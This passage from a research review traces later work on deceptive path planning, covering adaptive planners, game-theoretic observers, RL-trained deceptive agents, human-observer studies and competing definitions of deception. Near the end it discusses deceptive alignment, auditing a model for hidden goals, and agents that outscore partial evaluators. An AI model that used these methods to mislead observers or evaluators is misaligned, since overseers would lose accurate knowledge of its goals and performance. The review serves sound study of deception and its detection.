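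An agent that adapted after every episode also became less deceptive, because it was always preparing for the observer it had just faced. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second adjustment, made every two episodes and meant to anticipate how the observer will learn. Throughout, their planner kept the probability the observer assigned to the true goal lower than any other method did, though its paths were slightly longer. Some of this advantage may come from variety, since its routes spread out over the 400 episodes while the simpler adaptive agent's routes stayed close together.

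In a further test, pirates chased the agent by heading for the goal that the observer thought most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught the agent more often whichever method it used, though the increase was slowest for the new planner.

### Observers that act on what they believe

Many planners still assume that the observer only watches. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026), for example, plans for several agents at once but assumes a passive observer that expects optimal paths. In the convoy example, however, the observer watches to decide where to send an assassin, so what matters to the agent is the decision that results from the observer's belief.

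*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game in which the observer defends two possible goals. Each time the agent crosses an edge, the observer receives resources equal to the edge's cost and must commit them permanently to one goal. The agent tries to minimize the resources at its real goal, while the observer tries to maximize them. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

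In equilibrium, the observer defends the goal with the higher prior probability in proportion to the agent's new progress, which counts only when the agent comes closer to that goal than ever before. The rest of the time, the observer defends the other goal. If the real goal is the one with the higher prior, the expected resources there equal its distance from the start on any route that avoids the other goal, the same as if the observer had known the real goal. Deception therefore helps the agent only when it is heading for the goal with the lower prior.

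If the observer on the open grid gives the false goal (0,10) a prior of 0.6, the agent goes up to (5,10) and then right, and it meets 5 units of defence at (10,10) instead of 15. If the observer gives (10,10) the prior of 0.6 instead, the agent meets an expected 15 units whichever path it takes. In both cases the equilibrium path is the direct route from the 2017 paper. On maps with obstacles, an agent heading for the more expected goal may have to choose at random between turning off early and following the deceptive path for longer.

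On a 10 by 10 grid with obstacles, the equilibrium observer placed an average of 11.4 units at the real goal. An observer that inferred the goal from cost differences and defended the more likely one placed 11. The gain is small, and on open grids the two observers did equally well. On 20 by 20 grids with up to 40% of the cells blocked, the equilibrium paths did better against the equilibrium observer than paths designed to stay ambiguous or to exaggerate a false goal. The ambiguous paths did better than the exaggerating ones.

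In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (March 2025), Suttle, Milzman and colleagues describe an observer that acts only once, by placing an obstacle at one of a few possible sites. The observer picks the site that, given its beliefs, adds most to the agent's expected cost. They propose that the agent minimise either the expected cost that the observer thinks it can impose, which tends to produce ambiguous paths, or the actual cost of the obstacle that the observer would choose, which tends to produce exaggerated ones.

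Against such an observer, the agent may have to make the false goal look likelier by a large enough margin. Suppose one barrier would add 10 to the cost of reaching the real goal and another would add 6 to the cost of reaching the false one. At column 4 of the grid, with a multiplier of 0.1, the real goal has a probability of 0.45 and the false goal 0.55. The first barrier then has an expected effect of 4.5 and the second 3.3, so the observer blocks the real route. The agent must go as far left as column 2, where the real goal's probability is 0.35, before the observer prefers the other barrier.

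Suttle and colleagues tested their planner on two small grids against a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle and against the passive-observer methods from Savas, Verginis and Topcu's *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021). The passive-observer methods sometimes made detours towards goals that no available obstacle could affect. The new planner did best when the obstacle appeared during the "critical deception window", when the agent's position strongly affects the observer's beliefs and the obstacle strongly affects the agent's costs. This window covered steps 1 to 5 on the first grid and 19 to 30 on the second, although the older ambiguity method did better in the second window after step 26. Outside the windows the results were mixed.

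## How research on AI deception uses the paper

The planners in the 2017 paper need a map with known costs. Later researchers removed that requirement, mostly by using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards.

### From planned paths to trained agents

The agents that Liu and colleagues built in 2021 hide a reward function, the rule that determines what earns reward, instead of a destination. The observer has a list of candidate reward functions and judges them by action values instead of path costs. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. For each candidate r, the observer adds up how far the agent's actions fell short of the best ones available:

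divergence for r = Σ [Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′)], with the sum taken over the observed actions and the maximum over all actions a′ possible in s

The divergence is 0 if every action was the best one for r, and negative otherwise. The observer turns it into a probability with the exponential rule.

On a map, this is the cost-based observer in another form. Suppose the agent incurs a cost for each move, receives its only reward at the goal and values later rewards as highly as earlier ones. The divergence then equals minus the cost difference, minus the cost of the travel so far. The travel cost cancels as before. At (6,0) on the 11 by 11 grid, the real goal gets a probability of 0.88, as it does under the exponential rule with a multiplier of 1. This form is useful in practice because an agent can learn action values from experience, without a map.

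Liu and colleagues built two kinds of deceptive agent. The first considers only actions that make progress towards its real reward, and picks the one that leaves the observer most unsure which candidate reward is real. It zigzagged when it tried to keep every candidate plausible, so Liu and colleagues let it drop candidates that were no longer plausible. The second agent mixes progress with behaviour that looks irrational for every candidate. It was more deceptive, but some of its paths were over four times as long as the shortest one.

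In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu let actions have uncertain outcomes, such as a drive of unpredictable length. Their observer expects roughly efficient behaviour, and its probabilities again depend only on the start and the current state. To exaggerate a false goal, the agent minimises the expected total of this quantity over its path:

1 + P(real) − max P(false)

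This is 1 minus the simulation value from the 2017 paper. Every step adds to the total unless the observer is certain of a false goal, so long detours add a lot. When the researchers gave less weight to places far from the start, the planner reproduced the 2017 decoy route, which visits the false goal first. They also planned a drive through Manhattan using real traffic speeds. The agent took a shortest path when it had to arrive within 30 minutes with a probability of at least 0.8, but headed for the false goal first when the limit was 40 minutes.

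Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024), in *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, used the simulation value as a reward. They trained a neural network on six small grids, showing it only the nodes near the agent, and it worked without retraining on grids of up to 100 by 100. The agent earned the deception reward only at nodes it had not already visited, so it gained nothing by circling. They cite the 2017 paper among several earlier methods whose limits, such as needing perfect knowledge of the environment, they wanted to overcome.

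Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023) extended deceptive planning beyond movement in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*. Their three settings were stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, delivering packages by truck and plane, and crossing a grid with locked cells. Several of their methods use landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every plan for a goal, such as holding the key to a locked cell. An agent that achieves the landmarks of a false goal appears to be pursuing that goal.

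They tested 12 such methods on ten problems per setting, with two goal-recognition programs as observers. They also adapted the decoy route so that the agent first achieved the false goal closest to the real one. The simpler program then failed to rank the real goal first for 87% to 92% of the plan, depending on the setting, compared with 44% to 72% for optimal plans. The decoy plans cost about twice as much as optimal ones on the blocks and the grid, and about 55% more for deliveries.

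Price and colleagues scored each plan by dividing the share of its actions that are deceptive by the share of its cost that is extra. They call an action truthful if it belongs to some optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, and deceptive otherwise. On a plain grid, every detour scores 0.5, however long or misleading it is. Each step away from the goal adds two moves to the path, the step itself and one to make up for it, so the share of extra cost is always twice the share of deceptive actions.

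### Studies with human observers

Masters and Sardina's 2017 experiment used a program as the observer. Liu and colleagues instead recruited 69 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and told them the agent might try to hide its destination. Each person saw 38 partial paths, drawn at random from 480, and estimated how likely each destination was. The 480 paths came from an honest agent and three deceptive ones on 40 maps, and stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of their length.

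At 25% of the path, people did little better than chance. They were less accurate overall than the recognition program, even about the honest agent. At 75%, they still, on average, rated a false destination above the real one for the deceptive agents, while the program had already identified the real one. Early on, they made the same mistake about the honest agent, presumably because they expected a trick. The warning did not protect them and may have led them to distrust honest behaviour. But the study had no unwarned group, so its results cannot separate the effect of the warning from the difficulty of judging distances by eye.

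Savas, Verginis and Topcu compared their planner with Masters and Sardina's, again using people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw part of one path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The comparison also included a robot-motion method by Anca Dragan, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa, which adjusts a path step by step to make a false goal seem more likely.

| | First study | Second study |
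|---|---|---|
| Participants | 320 | 240 |
| Possible goals | 2 | 4 |
| Methods compared | New planner, decoy route, robot-motion method, shortest path | New planner, decoy route, robot-motion method |
| Participants per method and stopping point | 20 | 20 |
| Result for the decoy route | More deceptive than the robot-motion method and the shortest path | Less deceptive than the new planner |

In the first study, the new planner caused wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as the robot-motion method. Both the new planner and the decoy route misled people up to the halfway point. In the second study, the new planner did no better than the robot-motion method on people's first guesses, but it did better when the researchers also counted second guesses.

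The second result reflects the choice of false goal more than how decoy routes perform in general. The researchers sent the agent through the false goal nearest to the real one. That false goal happened to lie on the shortest path to the real goal, so the "deceptive" path was the same as the honest one. The 2017 formula for the target node also uses each false goal's distance from the start, and might have given a different false goal. Neither study tested the other three strategies from 2017.

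Both research teams also stopped each path at a percentage of its own length, which favours long paths. On the open grid, an agent that has covered 75% of the 25-unit decoy route still has 6.25 units left, compared with 3.75 on a shortest path. Comparing the agents at equal path completion would have avoided this.

### A citation in a survey of AI deception

*AI Deception*, a November 2025 survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, cites the 2017 paper in a passage on deceptive reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes deception into the training objective. The agent has a true reward, but it maximises a different one that also depends on what an observer believes. The survey contrasts this with deceptive alignment, in which a model with a goal its designers did not intend behaves well during training so that they will deploy it, even though nobody rewards it for deceiving.

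In their survey, Chen and colleagues divide the strategies of deceptive agents into dissimulation and simulation. Masters and Sardina took this distinction from Bell and Whaley, but the survey cites later papers for it. It cites the 2017 paper once, alongside two others, for the remark that deception may be a deliberate strategy, a defence or a by-product of learning. Masters and Sardina's planners do not learn, so their paper can support at most the first two. The passage uses none of the paper's measures or results.

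The survey suggests that deliberately deceptive agents may help researchers understand deception that emerges on its own. Researchers can at least use these agents to learn which behaviour misleads a given observer, but not whether ordinary training would produce that behaviour, because the designers put it there.

Recent work on path-planning takes more from the paper, though it doesn't always use the same model of the observer. For example, *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* keeps the problem of hiding one goal among several but uses the observer model that Savas, Verginis and Topcu developed.

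### Three definitions applied to three cases

Masters and Sardina's probability test calls a step deceptive if the real goal is not strictly the most probable. The survey's functional test instead treats behaviour as a signal. A signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- the receiver's response benefits the signaller, or could do so;
- the response is rational given what the receiver believes;
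- that belief is at odds with the signaller's own.

The third test comes from Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief and intention here are patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intends to cause an outcome if it would have been content with a different policy had that outcome been guaranteed.

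In their example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak one. A weak defender gains 2 by avoiding attack and 1 by retreating, but the attacker attacks anyone who retreats, so a weak defender stands its ground and gets 2 instead of 1. If the attacker were certain to stay away, the weak defender would retreat and get 3, so it stands its ground to influence the attacker. The attacker's best policy is still to leave alone a defender that stands its ground, even though that defender is weak a tenth of the time.

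The three tests give different results for an ambiguous shortest path, a deliberate detour, and an honest agent that has only one route. The first two cases use the open grid, with the real goal at (10,10) and the false one at (0,10). In the third, a single corridor runs from the start through a false goal 5 units away to the real goal 10 units away.

| Case | Probability test | Functional test | Intention test |
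|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10, then right 5 | Deceptive as far as (5,10) | Unclear while the observer is undecided | Not deceptive while the observer is undecided |
| Detour through (0,10) | Deceptive as far as (5,10) | Deceptive if the observer's response helps the agent | Deceptive if the agent took the detour to influence the observer's decision |
| Corridor through a false goal | Deceptive as far as the false goal | Can be deceptive if the observer guesses wrongly and the agent benefits | Not deceptive |

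On the ambiguous path, the observer gives each corner a probability of 0.5, while the agent knows which one is real. The functional test doesn't settle whether being unsure counts as having a belief that conflicts with the agent's. Under the intention test, an observer that divides its defences equally has no false belief. If the observer can defend only one corner and picks the wrong one, it acts as though the false goal were real. The agent has then deceived the observer if it chose the path for that purpose.

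The detour is the easiest case. It is 10 units longer than the shortest path, and an agent sure of the observer's response would avoid the extra distance.

Under the probability test, an honest agent in the corridor has a completion of 5 out of 10 at its last deceptive point (LDP). The agent has no other route, so it cannot have chosen this one to influence anybody, and it is not deceptive under the intention test. The case could still meet the three conditions of the functional test if the observer defended the false goal. However, Chen and colleagues add that a deceptive signal should become more likely the more it benefits the signaller, which cannot happen with only one route.

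### Objections to the probability test

The corridor illustrates the objection that the probability test ignores intention. Price and colleagues note that philosophers broadly agree that deception is deliberate, but that belief and intention are hard to attribute to machines. Some researchers therefore ask only whether behaviour "has the potential to mislead". That is good enough for a planner, because whoever asks it for a deceptive path supplies the intention, but less so for an auditor, who sees only the path. In the second study by Savas, Verginis and Topcu, the decoy route and the honest path were identical, so no measure based on the path alone could distinguish them. An auditor could distinguish them with the intention test, but only by knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

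Price and colleagues also object to counting ambiguity as deception. They argue that an observer who correctly believes the real goal is one of several has not been deceived. Liu and colleagues do count hiding as deception, but they describe their own aim as preserving privacy. An observer can fail to identify the goal even when no action is deceptive by Price and colleagues' definition. The optimal plans in their tests contain no such actions, yet the simpler program failed to rank the real goal first for 72% of the plan on the grid. The 2017 framework fits both views because it measures simulation separately. The simulation value is never above 0 on the ambiguous path, so anyone who regards ambiguity as privacy can use that measure and ignore ties.

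Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the 2017 paper and similar work treat deception as the goal itself. They argue that military deception serves a wider plan. Their proposed agent starts with its mission and works out which enemy actions would allow it to succeed and what the enemy would have to believe to take them. It then looks for uncertainties or biases it could exploit to create those beliefs. It avoids resource-intensive deception if it can succeed without it. The paper includes no implementation or experiments.

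The objection holds for the 2017 paper, whose measures do not record where the convoy's assassin goes. It applies less to later planners that model an observer's defences or obstacles, because they score a path by what the observer does. Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler compromise, a weighted sum of ordinary reward and deception, but the designer still has to decide how much weight to give deception.

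### Goals that nobody has listed

All the 2017 measures rely on the assumption that the real goal is on the observer's list of possible goals. Liu and colleagues defend this by saying that in strategic settings an observer usually has some idea of an opponent's likely goals. The assumption is reasonable for a convoy with five possible destinations.

The measures fail when the real goal is not on the observer's list. Suppose the observer on the open grid considers only (0,10) and (10,0), and the agent walks openly to (10,10). The real goal has a probability of 0 throughout, so every step counts as deceptive, including the last. Completion at the LDP is 15 out of 15, and density is 1 divided by 0. Every other path to (10,10) gets the same scores, so the scores provide no information about the agent's behaviour. Adding "some other goal" to the list does not help, because the observer cannot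 calculate the distance to an unspecified place.

To apply the paper's measures, an auditor who suspects an AI model of pursuing a hidden goal would need to list that goal and the other goals the model might have, then estimate the cost of reaching each one from each situation. Finding the hidden goal is usually the hard part. The measures are better suited to experiments in which researchers give a model a known goal and test whether somebody else can identify it.

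*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) defines deception without a list of goals. An evaluator sees and scores only part of what an agent does. The agent gains a deceptive advantage if its observed score is higher but does not reflect its true performance. For example, if the best policy has a true score of 10 and another has a true score of 7, the worse one can look at least as good only if the evaluator's errors favour it by 3 or more. Measuring the advantage instead requires a correct score for the agent's full behaviour, including the part the evaluator did not see.
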